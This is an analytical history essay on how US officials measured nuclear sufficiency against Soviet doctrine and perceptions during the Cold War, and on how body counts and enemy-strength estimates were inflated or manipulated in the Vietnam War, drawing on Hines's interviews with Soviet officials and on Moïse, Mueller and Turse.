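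Kitchen's staff worried more about the allies' trust. When the United States had clear nuclear superiority, it had promised to use nuclear weapons first, if necessary, to keep Soviet forces from overrunning NATO territory. The staff asked whether the Berlin strategy of 1962, which could force an American president to start a nuclear war, was still valid. They predicted that allies would demand a larger say in nuclear planning or seek accommodation with the East, and that President de Gaulle of France would have new chances to call the United States unreliable. They doubted that any answer would fully reassure Europe.

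But they also listed several restraints on Soviet leaders that did not depend on the number of American missiles. An attack would unite NATO, whose conventional forces could resist a small one. A larger attack might escalate. Soviet leaders might doubt that the United States would risk its own cities for Europe, but they could not be certain.

The review is good evidence that the government thought resolve and perceptions mattered. It is less clear that leaving them out of the damage tables led McNamara to buy the wrong number of missiles. Europeans who doubted that a president would sacrifice New York for Hamburg would have doubted it almost as much if the United States had 1,200 Minutemen instead of 1,000. The omission matters more in a choice between extra missiles and extra troops in Europe, because troops can resist a limited attack without destroying any cities. McNamara had pressed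 the allies to strengthen their conventional forces for much the same reason.

### Four criteria for having enough

The Nixon administration tried to write some of the missing factors into the requirement. The National Security Council's *Criteria for Strategic Sufficiency*, issued on 24 June 1969, defined "strategic sufficiency" (enough nuclear force) by four tests. The right-hand column shows what an official would have to know to apply each test.

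| Criterion | What an official would have to know |
|---|---|
| High confidence that the US could retaliate strongly enough to deter an all-out surprise attack on its strategic forces | How much damage Soviet leaders would find unacceptable |
| No incentive for the Soviet Union to strike first in a crisis | What Soviet leaders would expect from striking and from waiting |
| No Soviet ability to cause significantly more deaths and industrial damage than the Soviet Union would suffer | Losses on both sides, and what counts as "significantly" more |
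| Defenses that keep damage from small attacks or accidental launches low | The size of such attacks, and what counts as "low" |

The second criterion comes closest to the critics' concern, since it depends on how Soviet leaders would see a crisis. The third changed the calculation most. If a war would kill 60 million Soviet citizens and 100 million Americans, it would meet McNamara's standard of killing a quarter of the Soviet population but not the third criterion. The United States would then have to threaten more Soviet deaths or protect more Americans. Kitchen's staff had already warned that the Soviet Union might be able to kill more people than the United States could, because it had larger missiles and Americans lived closer together.

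None of the four dealt with the allies' doubts. The directive defined sufficiency only "as far as nuclear attacks on the United States are concerned", so the definition did not cover a threat to Berlin, where American resolve was most in question.

The argument over counting also continued despite the criteria. The National Security Council's minutes of the 18 June meeting, from which the criteria came, record a briefing that gave the Soviet Union a two-to-one advantage in throw weight, the payload its missiles could carry. When Nixon asked why multiple warheads mattered, he added, "Forget payload; enough is enough." Melvin Laird, his Secretary of Defense, replied to a similar question that throw weight would make a big difference in the long run. Nixon also asked how anyone could talk of a Soviet first strike if the United States could maintain "30% a.d." He apparently meant assured destruction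 of 30 percent of the Soviet population, so he was still reasoning with McNamara's measure even as he adopted broader criteria.

Four years later an interagency group reviewed the criteria under a memorandum known as NSSM 169. Its *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169* called them "vague and subject to varying interpretations". The treaty limiting missile defenses had also made the fourth criterion largely meaningless. More seriously, the group thought the threat of large-scale retaliation might no longer be credible against "anything but a massive attack on the United States". The smallest attack in the main American war plan used 2,500 warheads.

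The group proposed smaller attacks on selected targets, with the rest of the force held back as a threat. By the earlier arithmetic, Soviet leaders would expect 10 units of damage from a threat of 20 units that they thought had an even chance of being carried out, but only 1 unit from a threat of 100 that they thought had a 1 percent chance. The proposal assumed that both governments would stop when their losses grew too large. The group admitted that this might fail, and that nobody was "even highly confident" of understanding what would deter the Soviet Union or China.

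Officials had now put perceptions at the center of the analysis, but they could not predict how others would see the new policy. Adversaries might take restraint for weakness, or find a limited threat easier to believe. Allies might conclude that the United States had become more willing to defend them, or that it hoped to confine a nuclear war to Europe.

### Counting for appearances

Balzer reports that Schlesinger endorsed the group's work in July 1973, within weeks of becoming Secretary of Defense. Nixon approved a revised version the following January. Schlesinger then told Congress that Washington needed options "other than suicide or surrender" after a limited attack, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Schlesinger’s Limited Nuclear Options* (2006).

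Schlesinger also wanted American forces to look equal to Soviet ones, a goal he called "essential equivalence". He argued that allies, neutral countries and adversaries judged power by simple comparisons, so a force that seemed inferior could weaken the United States politically even if it would work well in a war. His concern with appearances quickly led back to numbers. In a passage from his 1974 report, reprinted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, he warned that new Soviet missiles could raise the throw weight of the Soviet land-based force from 6 or 7 million pounds to between 10 and 12 million. With multiple warheads, that force could carry about 7,000 weapons of one to two megatons.

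He was partly concerned about real military ability, since so many accurate warheads might destroy American missiles in their silos. But equivalence also required deciding what to count. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* remarked at the time that there was "no objective way to quantify nuclear capability", and that the debate usually relied on three measurements, including launchers and throw weight. By Balzer's figures, the Soviet Union had 1,572 land-based and 815 submarine-launched missiles in 1975. The American totals had been fixed at 1,054 and 656. The United States had more warheads, however, because it had been quicker to put several on each missile, so either country could look ahead depending on the measure.

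The objection to counting therefore led to more counting. Assured destruction had at least given officials a stopping point. If the Soviet Union built 500 missiles that posed no threat to the American ability to retaliate, McNamara's tables would barely change, but a policy of looking equal would require a response even if the missiles were nearly useless. The working group had partly anticipated this. It listed the feeling that the country must match the pace of Soviet weapons development among the reasons for the B-1 bomber and the Trident submarine. It also warned that special interests might use the new policy to lobby for marginal programs.

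Schlesinger did try to learn what Soviet leaders noticed. In October 1973 he put Andrew Marshall, a friend from RAND, in charge of the new Office of Net Assessment. Marshall's tasks included starting a research program on Soviet perceptions. He later recalled asking what the Soviets paid attention to and what gave the United States "high scores in their books". This research addressed the critics' argument more directly than a comparison of throw weight did, because it investigated the adversary's beliefs. By Marshall's account, it showed that Soviet leaders cared most about the ability to destroy military forces. He concluded that the United States had to buy more of that ability, which both he and Schlesinger had favored before the research began.

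### Does the nuclear balance change behavior?

Enthoven answered the critics that analysis had never replaced judgment. In the early 1960s he said that officials had to rely more on analysis instead of "placing exclusive reliance on their experience and judgment". In *How Much Is Enough?*, he and Smith made open and explicit analysis one of their main principles, much as Wohlstetter had. Kaysen's case against 1,200 missiles supports them, since he built it from the Pentagon's own table. But openness works best for assumptions that are in the table, and Kitchen's staff had no figure for allied trust to set beside the estimates of Soviet deaths.

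The political scientist Robert Jervis accepted that resolve was crucial but denied that it depended much on the number of weapons. In "Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter" (1979), he argued that once each country can destroy the other whatever happens, the outcome of a crisis depends on which government cares more about the issue and will run more risk, and extra warheads change neither. Jervis also pointed out that American officials could create the problem they feared, because other governments were more likely to think a Soviet lead in missiles mattered if those officials kept saying it did.

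There was little evidence that others acted on the nuclear balance. In *Force Without War* (1978), Barry Blechman and Stephen Kaplan studied 215 incidents between 1946 and 1975 in which the United States used its armed forces for political purposes. They did not find that the United States fared worse as its nuclear advantage shrank. But most of these incidents were far less dangerous than the Cuban missile crisis, so they are a weak test of what happens when nuclear war seems possible.

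In "Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve" (2013), Matthew Kroenig studied crises between nuclear-armed countries and reached the opposite conclusion from Jervis. In his data, the country with more nuclear weapons won roughly half the time and its opponent less than a fifth of the time. He argued that superiority helps a country win by strengthening its resolve, because a leader who expects to suffer less in a nuclear war will accept a higher risk of one.

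If a leader would lose 10 units by backing down and 100 in a war, the leader should accept up to a 10 percent risk of war. If a superior force cuts the loss from war to 50, the acceptable risk doubles to 20 percent. But if the loss from war would be 1,000 units and superiority cuts it only to 900, the acceptable risk rises from 1 percent to about 1.1 percent. Jervis thought the superpowers were in roughly the second situation, and McNamara's 1963 estimates of American casualties supported this view.

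Kroenig's sample is also small. His 52 observations are 26 pairs of countries, each counted once from each side, and they come from only 20 crises. The superior country was often the United States, which may have won for other reasons. In "Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail", published the same year, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 threats that countries made between 1918 and 2001 to force others to change course, and found that countries with nuclear weapons were no more likely to get their way. This doesn't directly contradict Kroenig, because many of the targets had no nuclear weapons and because making a country give something up is usually harder than deterring an attack.

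David Logan, in "The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It" (2022), measured the balance in several ways and found no consistent link between superiority and success. Even if Kroenig is right, his result gives little help with McNamara's decision, because the United States would still have been far ahead with either 950 Minutemen or 1,200. McNamara later put the American advantage during the Cuban missile crisis at about 20 to 1.

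## Did assured destruction misread Soviet doctrine?

McNamara had two expectations about Soviet leaders that he could not check with his damage tables. He assumed they would find the loss of a fifth or a quarter of their population as intolerable as an American president would. He also hoped they would come to accept mutual vulnerability as stable. In his 1967 San Francisco speech he described an "action-reaction phenomenon", in which each superpower built forces in response to the other's, so American restraint might bring Soviet restraint.

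American analysts had a poor record of predicting Soviet forces when they assumed the Soviet Union shared their preferences. In *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (The Strategy Bridge, 2022), Balzer recounts that in 1955 they forecast nearly 800 Soviet heavy bombers by 1960, partly because they expected the Soviet Union to copy the American bomber fleet. The Soviet Union never built them, and until the early 1960s it spent more on air defenses than on strategic offensive forces.

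### The case that Moscow planned to win

Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, attacked both assumptions in "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War", published in *Commentary* in July 1977. He argued that a country that had lost perhaps 60 million people since 1914 to wars, famine and purges must define unacceptable damage differently from the United States. He also read Soviet military writing as a program for winning a nuclear war by striking first, having more weapons than the enemy, aiming them at the enemy's forces and protecting the Soviet population. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) quotes his summary of the Soviet view, that the better-prepared country "could win and emerge a viable society".

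Pipes and his allies relied heavily on *Military Strategy*, a 1962 book edited by Marshal Vasily Sokolovsky. They trusted such texts because Soviet officers wrote them for other officers. The Hoover Institution later defended Pipes, arguing that from the late 1960s the Soviet Union worked hard to persuade Americans that it shared their ideas about nuclear war, while its military set out its real thinking in dry professional literature.

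Pipes's argument didn't require the Soviet Union to be planning an attack. Harvard International Review's *Implications of Soviet Strategy* explains that a country expecting to win an all-out nuclear war can escalate a smaller dispute with confidence, because its opponent will probably back down.

Colin Gray, a British-born strategist, objected more to what the Pentagon counted. In "Nuclear Strategy: The Case for a Theory of Victory" (1979), he argued that the Soviet Union could recover from enormous losses of people and industry if the state survived. On this view, the Pentagon's percentages of dead citizens and ruined factories were a poor measure of what Soviet leaders feared. Gray later wrote that history and geography give countries different "national styles" of thinking about war.

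Pipes had already had a chance to test his reading against secret intelligence. In 1976 the director of the CIA asked a group of outsiders, known as Team B, to write a rival to the official estimate of Soviet strategic forces. Pipes led the group, which included Paul Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995) quotes their conclusion that Soviet leaders believed "nuclear war could be fought and won". The CIA had deliberately chosen people with "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat, so their agreement proves little. But the official estimate that December also reported that Soviet military doctrine considered nuclear war winnable, though the State Department's intelligence bureau refused to describe Soviet objectives that way.

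One Team B member told WGBH that the Carter administration first rejected the group's conclusion, then reached a similar one and issued a new targeting policy, PD-59. According to Hines, the policy threatened what American intelligence thought Soviet leaders valued most: their personal power, the Soviet state and their hold on Eastern Europe.

Fritz Ermarth, a government analyst, took a middle position. In the CIA's *Contrasts in American and Soviet Strategic Thought*, he suggested that Soviet planners wanted to be able to survive and win a nuclear war partly because they thought this would help prevent one. If so, Soviet preparations to fight could not show whether the country's leaders were confident of winning or afraid of attack.

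### Forces without a plan

Andrew Marshall had raised a different objection a decade before Pipes. In *Problems of Estimating Military Power* (Marshall 1966), he argued that analysts could not deduce an opponent's forces from its doctrine or objectives, because large military organizations do not carry out a single rational plan. He and Joseph Loftus had traced the development of Soviet forces from the end of the Second World War to the early 1960s and concluded that the usual explanations of it were substantially wrong. Under Stalin, Soviet military theory stagnated, yet the Soviet Union began its atomic weapons and missile programs and made air defense a priority. In the mid-1950s, after Stalin's death, officers debated strategy at length, but the forces changed very little.

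Marshall also thought American analysts misunderstood those debates. When a Soviet tank marshal opposed spending more on rockets, they treated this as his considered opinion about modern war. Marshall thought the officer was probably speaking for the Tank Forces, which wanted to keep their share of the budget.

Marshall saw the same problem in a planning game at RAND. The players, acting for each superpower, quickly scrapped ineffective weapons and built forces around one coherent policy, whereas real forces were much messier. Studies of business firms suggested that this was partly because leaders choose among the few options their subordinates offer, often take the first satisfactory one, and draw sweeping lessons from single episodes. Marshall concluded that nobody understood military organizations well enough to forecast their forces more than four or five years ahead.

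Marshall's argument challenges Pipes as much as McNamara. Pipes treated Soviet forces as the product of a doctrine, and McNamara expected Soviet planners to respond sensibly to American moves. Marshall doubted that anyone in Moscow had that much control. But he had no better forecasting method to offer, and he considered McNamara's cost-effectiveness studies the most sophisticated estimates of military power then available.

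### Asking Soviet officials

As the Cold War ended, it became possible to ask Soviet planners these questions. John Hines, a former US Army officer and government analyst, interviewed them for *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985*, which he wrote with Ellis Mishulovich and John Shull for the Pentagon contractor BDM. Marshall sponsored the study. Hines also submitted largely the same work as a doctoral thesis, which reproduces interviews with 22 Soviet officers, officials and analysts and seven American officials.

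Where he could, Hines asked everyone the same questions. He tried to interview people separately and went back to almost all the Soviet officials who contributed. He compared their answers with lectures from the Soviet General Staff's academy and with its formerly secret journal. But he could not get useful records from the Soviet archives for the years after 1963, so he depended on memories that were sometimes decades old. For example, Vitalii Kataev, a senior Communist Party official who dealt with the arms industry, insisted that the American MX missile dated from the mid-1960s, although the program began in the 1970s.

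The officials also had reason to make themselves look peaceful and sensible in retrospect, so their unflattering admissions deserve more weight. They said that the Soviet Union had sought nuclear superiority and that Andrei Grechko, defense minister from 1967 to 1976, had favored striking first.

### Eighty million dead

In June 1968 Iurii Mozzhorin, head of the main Soviet missile research institute, presented its modeling to a Defense Ministry council that included Grechko. The institute had found that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war, whether it struck first or retaliated. According to Hines's chronology, officials suppressed the conclusion.

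Four years later the General Staff showed Soviet leaders the results of a simulated American first strike that killed 80 million citizens and destroyed 85 percent of the country's industrial capacity. General Andriian Danilevich recalled that Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, was then asked to press a button ordering retaliation. Brezhnev turned pale, his hand trembled, and he asked Grechko several times whether this was definitely an exercise. Danilevich said the political leadership took part in no other nuclear exercise through 1990. His is the only account of the scene, but it fits what the other officers said about their leaders' fear of nuclear war.

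Brezhnev's reaction counts heavily against Pipes. The 60 million deaths Pipes cited had occurred over several decades, whereas the exercise showed Brezhnev a loss of 80 million people in a single war. His reaction is weaker evidence for McNamara's particular numbers. The simulated loss was about a third of the Soviet population, more than the Pentagon's criterion required, and it came from a full American attack, not retaliation by whatever survived a Soviet one. The exercise therefore didn't establish whether Brezhnev would have been equally frightened by losing 20 percent of the population, or even 5 percent.

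### Fear of an American first strike

Nearly all the Soviet officials told Hines they had believed the United States was preparing to strike first. Differences in how the two countries measured damage contributed to this fear. In the mid-1960s Soviet engineers set off conventional explosives around missile silos to imitate nuclear blasts at ground level. They found that a blast within a kilometer would probably disable the missile. They counted a missile as destroyed if it could not launch on time, within a matter of hours.

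American planners wanted permanent damage that satellites could see, such as a demolished silo door, so they preferred air bursts. By Soviet calculations, air bursts were only 15 to 25 percent as effective as ground bursts. Each country seems to have assumed that the other measured damage the same way it did. McNamara was counting on many of the American missiles in silos to survive an attack. But when Soviet satellites photographed the silos standing close together with little overhead protection, the General Staff concluded that the missiles could not survive and must be meant for a first strike.

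Soviet officers had good reason to worry about their own missiles. In the 1960s crews needed five or six hours to fuel them and another two or three to attach the warheads. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had led the missile forces' science committee, calculated that the Soviet Union could launch only 2 percent of its missiles after a full-scale attack. The missile forces' institute put the figure at 10 percent. By these estimates, the Soviet Union could have launched about 31 or 157 of the 1,572 land-based missiles it had in 1975.

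A government that expects to lose less by striking first can fear nuclear war and still be tempted to start one. Suppose its leaders expect to lose 100 units if the enemy strikes first and 70 if they strike first themselves. If they see a 10 percent chance of an enemy attack, waiting has an expected loss of 10, so they wait. If they think the chance is above 70 percent, striking first has the lower expected loss.

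Around 1980 the Soviet Union renounced preemption, a strike to forestall an attack that seemed imminent, but its military apparently never gave up the option. According to Burr and Savranskaya, the study warned that American officials came to underestimate the risk of preemption and might have provoked it in an extreme crisis. Assured destruction could deter Soviet leaders from a deliberate attack and still leave this danger.

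### Superiority as security

McNamara was mostly wrong about stability. The Soviets estimated that better accuracy and other improvements had tripled the effective power of the American arsenal by the early 1980s. If technology could change the balance that much, equality offered little safety, and Soviet strategists considered the balance stable only if their country was clearly ahead. Danilevich said the Soviet Union never regarded its own vulnerability as desirable. Vitalii Tsygichko, a General Staff modeler, said the Soviet Union officially adopted parity only after 1985.

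Pipes and Team B were right about the drive for superiority, but wrong to treat it as evidence that Soviet leaders expected to win a war. Hines concluded that the Soviet Union would probably have kept building even if the United States had cut back. American weapons influenced the quality of Soviet ones. For example, the Soviet Union developed missiles with multiple warheads in response to American models. But the number of Soviet weapons depended much more on Soviet domestic politics.

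Hines found that the arms industry often had more say over those numbers than the military did. Kataev described how Aleksandr Makarov, the director of a missile factory, asked Dmitrii Ustinov, who became defense minister in 1976, to take a few dozen extra missiles. Ustinov asked what he would do with them. Makarov replied, "how will we feed the workers?" and Ustinov took the missiles. One general said the Soviet Union had up to 12 types of intercontinental missile in service at once because each designer got his own way.

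In July 1969 Brezhnev gathered 50 to 60 officials near Yalta to choose between two new missiles. Grechko backed the one with six warheads. Mstislav Keldysh, president of the Academy of Sciences, favored a four-warhead missile that was more likely to survive an attack, and argued that the country had to be able to retaliate. The officials accepted Keldysh's principle and then approved both missiles. An American analyst who later saw both in service could easily have mistaken this compromise for a plan to fight a nuclear war.

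Military officers had an obvious motive for blaming industry, but Kataev and other officials who had worked with the arms makers gave much the same account. Marshall was still not persuaded that the arms industry had determined force levels, according to Burr and Savranskaya. They describe a September 1995 memorandum in which he noted that Hines had left BDM before finishing the report and said that he was not entirely satisfied with it.

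This is a little surprising, since the finding supports Marshall's 1966 argument that organizations shape forces. But Marshall did not claim that one organization dominated the rest, and the interviews alone cannot establish that one did. Even if Hines exaggerated the power of industry, the case against deducing Soviet forces from a rational plan still holds.

### The trouble with published doctrine

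Pipes was right that official Soviet doctrine promised victory. Tsygichko explained that the government needed to maintain the belief in victory for ideological reasons. Danilevich said that after the 1972 study, modelers made the predicted destruction look more acceptable by choosing convenient assumptions, such as that some American warheads would miss or fail to explode. The Soviet Union was producing false counts of its own, and readers of its military literature could not easily tell what its leaders privately believed.

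Sokolovsky's book was also out of date by the time Pipes wrote. Hines calls the years from 1960 to 1965 a time of "nuclear euphoria", after which the General Staff slowly lost confidence that nuclear weapons had much military use. He complained that in the early 1980s some American analysts still quoted statements from the 1950s and 1960s as current doctrine.

Brezhnev's public remarks were closer to the truth on this point. Time's *Soviet nuclear strategy has aroused U.S. suspicions* reports that he repeatedly called nuclear war "unwinnable" and "madness". But public sources also misled optimists. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, concluded largely from open publications and conversations with Soviet negotiators that Soviet leaders saw mutual deterrence as basically stable, a view the interviews contradict.

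Official statements were no better a guide to what Soviet leaders would do in a limited war. Officials publicly threatened massive retaliation for any nuclear attack, while the General Staff privately studied smaller responses. Hines asked Kataev, who had worked closely with the leadership for 18 years, what the leaders would have done if three American warheads had hit remote military targets. Kataev thought for a long time and said he didn't know.

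## What did the body count measure in Vietnam?

In Vietnam, McNamara's department had to measure a real war rather than the hypothetical one in his nuclear tables, and officials struggled to tell who was winning. Allied generals in the Second World War could follow their progress on a map, but South Vietnam had no front line. The American aim was to keep an existing government in power, and guerrillas often returned to a village once the troops had left, so capturing ground was little evidence of progress.

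Washington never allowed large ground invasions of Laos or North Vietnam, as Moïse explains in *The War in Numbers*, so the United States could not end the war by conquest. The military placed much of its hope in attrition, which meant killing communist soldiers in the South until too few remained to win. *Are We Winning?* (Mushen and Schroden, 2014), a history of how the US military assesses its operations, describes the body count as the main measure of progress from 1966 to 1968.

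Officials had plenty of other data, including ratings of how secure each hamlet was. According to HistoryNet's *Measuring the Metrics Problem in Vietnam*, a review of a book by the historian Gregory Daddis, the Army produced 14,000 pounds of reports a day. McNamara encouraged the counting, but Moïse doubts that the military would have counted much less without him. Its briefings were still full of statistics long after he left.

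### The crossover point

Attrition could work only if the enemy lost soldiers faster than it could replace them. Planners used the term "crossover point" for the moment when this began. They expected the communist forces to shrink after that until their leaders saw that they could not win and either gave up or negotiated. General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam from 1964 to 1968, said, "We'll just go on bleeding them until Hanoi wakes up" (quoted in Mueller, 1980, *The Search for the "Breaking Point" in Vietnam*).

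This test is sensitive to errors. Suppose American and South Vietnamese units report 10,000 enemy dead a month, and the enemy finds 7,500 replacements.

| What really happened | Real enemy deaths | Replacements | Monthly change in enemy strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every report was correct | 10,000 | 7,500 | −2,500 |
| 20% of the reported dead were not enemy soldiers | 8,000 | 7,500 | −500 |
| 30% were not enemy soldiers | 7,000 | 7,500 | +500 |
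| 30% were not, but another 1,000 soldiers died unseen | 8,000 | 7,500 | −500 |

According to the reported figures, the war has already passed the crossover point, where enemy losses exceed replacements. But if 30 percent of the reported deaths are false and no deaths went unreported, replacements still exceed losses. A force of 250,000 would appear to shrink to 220,000 in a year while it actually grew to 256,000. The conclusion changes when the error passes 25 percent, so a general would have to know the error rate to within a few percentage points. He would also need a reliable estimate of replacements, which nobody could count directly.

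In April 1967 Westmoreland told President Johnson that the enemy seemed to have reached the crossover point the month before, except in the two northernmost provinces.

### False counts

In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general turned political scientist, sent a questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam. Frank Jones reports in *Post-War Truth Telling* that 64 percent completed it. Of those, 61 percent, or about 68 generals, described the body count as "often inflated", 26 percent thought it was accurate within reason, and 3 percent thought it was too low.

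Mueller criticized the survey's wording because a general could believe both that units often inflated the count and that it was accurate within reason. The word "often" also doesn't indicate how large the exaggerations were. Kinnard overstated his own result. An obituary, *Douglas Kinnard Army brigadier general and professor dies at 91* (2013), quotes him telling *The Washington Post* that 61 percent had called the count "grossly exaggerated". The survey is good evidence that false reports were common, but it can't show how far they distorted the total.

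Moïse quotes Norman Schwarzkopf, who later led American forces in the 1991 Gulf War, as saying that headquarters would radio him after a battle for a body count. When he said he didn't know it, they told him to make one up, so he would say 250. The American command in Saigon then added 28 losses, and later 35, for every 100 known dead, to allow for soldiers who would die of their wounds or never fight again. At the later rate, a made-up count of 250 became about 338 losses.

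Estimates of the total error differ widely. Westmoreland cited studies suggesting that the count was, if anything, too low. One of them apparently compared the 1966 count with 70 captured enemy documents and found a difference of only 1.8 percent. Enthoven's office reviewed the same documents and concluded that the count was at least 30 percent too high.

The body count also missed many deaths. The communists tried hard to carry off their dead, many of their soldiers died of disease, and American troops could seldom inspect places that aircraft or artillery had hit. Moïse thinks fewer than half of the communist soldiers who died did so where their opponents could see and count the bodies. In his view, the uncounted dead at least roughly balanced the false reports.

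The official American total was 950,765 communist battle deaths from 1965 to 1974. Mueller thought 500,000 to 600,000 more likely. Vietnam's defense ministry has since reported 849,018 military dead between 1955 and 1975. About a third of them died outside combat, which would leave roughly 566,000 combat deaths. More than 300,000 soldiers are still missing, so that figure may be too low. Moïse and Mueller disagree less than they seem to, because Moïse was considering all losses, including disease, while Mueller was considering only deaths in battle.

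Even if the errors cancelled out in the total, they would not have cancelled out for each unit. Suppose one battalion kills 70 soldiers and reports 100, while another kills 100 with artillery in thick forest and reports 70. Their combined figure is correct, but a general who uses the reports to judge which battalion fights better will choose the wrong one.

### Operation Speedy Express

The best-known case of a suspicious count is Operation Speedy Express, which the 9th Infantry Division carried out in the Mekong Delta under Major General Julian Ewell from December 1968 through May 1969. The official results were 10,899 enemy dead and 267 American, according to an investigation by the journalist Nick Turse (Type Investigations, 2008). The division captured only 748 weapons, about one for every 15 enemy dead.

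Captured weapons are a useful check on the body count because a soldier had to hand in a weapon but could report a body without producing one. In 1970 a sergeant from the division wrote anonymously to Westmoreland, by then the Army's chief of staff, to explain how units got around this. They would report that the weapons had been destroyed by gunfire or had fallen into a canal or rice paddy. The sergeant added that many of the canals and all of the paddies had no water in the dry season.

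The Army's innocent explanation for recovering so few weapons, as the official commemoration page *Operation SPEEDY EXPRESS Begins* summarizes it, was that the ground was swampy and many engagements took place at night or involved aircraft. The command in Saigon also said that many of the dead were unarmed guerrillas. Some of this is plausible, but it also makes the body count less credible, because a helicopter crew that could not land at night to collect a rifle could not check whether the dead man had been carrying one.

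Terrain doesn't easily explain the differences within the division either. An officer who analyzed its records found that one of its ten infantry battalions captured 40 percent of the weapons, about six times the average for the other nine. That battalion may have fought on drier ground or met better-armed units, but it may also have been more careful about whom it shot.

Turse's witnesses described helicopter crews and snipers shooting people in the fields because they ran. One American official thought as many as 5,000 of the dead were civilians, and the Army's inspector general later estimated 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties. If 5,000 of the counted dead were civilians, the rest of the count still comes to about eight fighters for every weapon the division captured. Either the reported dead included more than 5,000 civilians, or units invented bodies, or many weapons really did disappear.

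Ewell and his deputy, Ira Hunt, denied being obsessed with the body count and wrote that their methods had made the war less brutal. Hunt told Turse he found it unbelievable that soldiers would shoot civilians to raise a count.

### Rewards for a high count

Units had strong reasons to report large numbers. Moïse writes that officers who failed to do so hurt their chances of promotion. An internal Army review of the sergeant's letter warned that if commanders also linked rest periods, leave and medals to the body count, the pressure to kill indiscriminately, or at least to report every dead Vietnamese as an enemy, would be "practically irresistible". According to History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard*, one general who answered Kinnard wrote that many commanders sent false reports to keep their jobs.

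Kinnard once overheard a colonel commanding a brigade tell a senior general that the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in the South, were getting harder to find. The general replied that brigade commanders were not hard to find, implying that he could replace the colonel.

The Pentagon also compared divisions. A history excerpted on Bookmate reports that the 9th Division's kill ratio, the number of enemy dead for each American killed, rose from 24 to 1 in the first month of Speedy Express to 134 to 1 in April 1969. By then the 9th accounted for a third of the total enemy dead for the eight divisions the Pentagon was tracking. That month the Army promoted Ewell to lead II Field Force, then the largest American combat command in the world.

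The body count may not have earned him the promotion, and an officer could succeed without pursuing a high one. HistoryNet quotes General Frederick Weyand, who commanded the 25th Infantry Division, saying that he didn't know his division's body count "and I didn't care a hell of a lot". Weyand later became the last American commander in Vietnam and then the Army's chief of staff.

A strict inspector might have caught officers who invented bodies, but counting bodies would not have exposed soldiers who shot a farmer and reported him as a guerrilla. The second case is closer to Goodhart's law, because the pressure to raise the count changed whom soldiers killed. Such killings could also damage the war effort directly, since each one raised the count while probably turning a family against the government the Americans were defending.

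Moïse gives a milder example that required no false reporting. In 1964 American advisers began judging South Vietnam's coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched each month. The patrols moved from areas where they were more likely to find guerrillas to crowded fishing grounds, where they could search many boats quickly.

### Who counted as the enemy?

The command in Saigon also had to estimate the enemy's size to know whether it was shrinking. This estimate, which intelligence officers call the order of battle, covered regular troops, support units, guerrillas and village militia, and the communists' political organization.

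Much of the U.S. command's estimate of enemy strength was guesswork presented with false precision. In January 1966 the command put the enemy's political organization at 39,175 people, and it repeated that exact number until October 1967. Its estimate for guerrillas and militia stayed at 112,760 from May 1966 to October 1967.

In May 1967, a few weeks after Westmoreland had told Johnson about the crossover point, Westmoreland's intelligence chief, Joseph McChristian, was ready to correct these figures. The correction would have roughly doubled the count for the political category and raised the count of guerrillas and militia by more than half. Westmoreland worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react, and he blocked the change.

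The CIA then argued for higher figures at a series of conferences that summer. Even the lowest estimates that the military's own analysts could make any case for put the total at well over 400,000, while the published figure was 297,000. McChristian's successor, Phillip Davidson, told his officers that headquarters would not accept a number above the one the press already had. Westmoreland and his deputy, Creighton Abrams, suggested leaving the militia out of the count.

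There was a reasonable case for leaving militia out of the enemy's strength estimate. Many were part-time and badly armed, so counting them with trained soldiers gave a poor idea of what an American battalion might face. But they could plant mines, and American units counted them when they died. The body count and the strength estimate have to cover the same people. Suppose 3,000 of the 7,000 real deaths in the earlier example were militia. If headquarters removed militia from the strength estimate but not from the body count, it would think the remaining force had lost 7,000 soldiers when it had lost 4,000.

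The timing also suggests that accuracy was not the main concern. The September 1967 total for enemy strength was 295,840. In October the command raised its figures for guerrillas and support troops but dropped the militia and the political organization from the count, and the total fell to 235,852. This change in counting lowered the total by 59,988, a reduction that would have taken two years at the apparent rate of attrition in the earlier example.

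Pressure for low numbers soon affected the estimate of regular North Vietnamese troops, the easiest part of the enemy to count. The command listed 55,744 of these troops in South Vietnam on 31 January 1968, as the communists began the Tet Offensive against cities and bases across the country. By July it admitted that there had been 93,501. Moïse thinks officials might have taken warnings of an offensive more seriously if the command had acknowledged the buildup.

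### The losses Hanoi accepted

Even accurate figures for losses and strength would not have shown when North Vietnam's leaders would give up. Pentagon analysts concluded that killing could not exhaust the country's supply of young men, so reaching the crossover point depended partly on how many of them Hanoi was willing to send. In the earlier example, the figure of 7,500 replacements a month reflects a political decision as much as a physical limit. If Hanoi responded to 10,000 real deaths by sending 10,500 soldiers, replacements would again exceed losses.

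Mueller tried to work out how unusual this willingness was. He divided his estimate of 500,000 to 600,000 communist battle deaths by a prewar population of 20 million, counting nearly 16 million people in the North and roughly 4 million supporters in the South. He compared the result with figures for about 100 international wars since 1816.

| Country or side | Battle deaths as a share of prewar population |
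|---|---|
| Vietnamese communists | 2.5–3% |
| China and North Korea together, Korean War | Under 0.2% |
| Japan, Second World War | 1.4% |
| Germany, First World War | 2.7% |
| France, First World War | 3.3% |
| Germany and the Soviet Union, Second World War | 4.4% each |

Hardly any of the hundreds of participants in these wars had lost even 2 percent. The 4 million figure is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. Counting only the North's population gives a loss of 3.1 to 3.8 percent, and counting the whole of Vietnam gives 1.7 to 2 percent, which is still more than Japan lost.

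Mueller concluded from this that American leaders were mistaken in expecting Hanoi to give in, but had good historical grounds for expecting it. Most countries that suffered such losses were fighting for their survival, whereas North Vietnam could have stopped fighting in the South and kept its own state.

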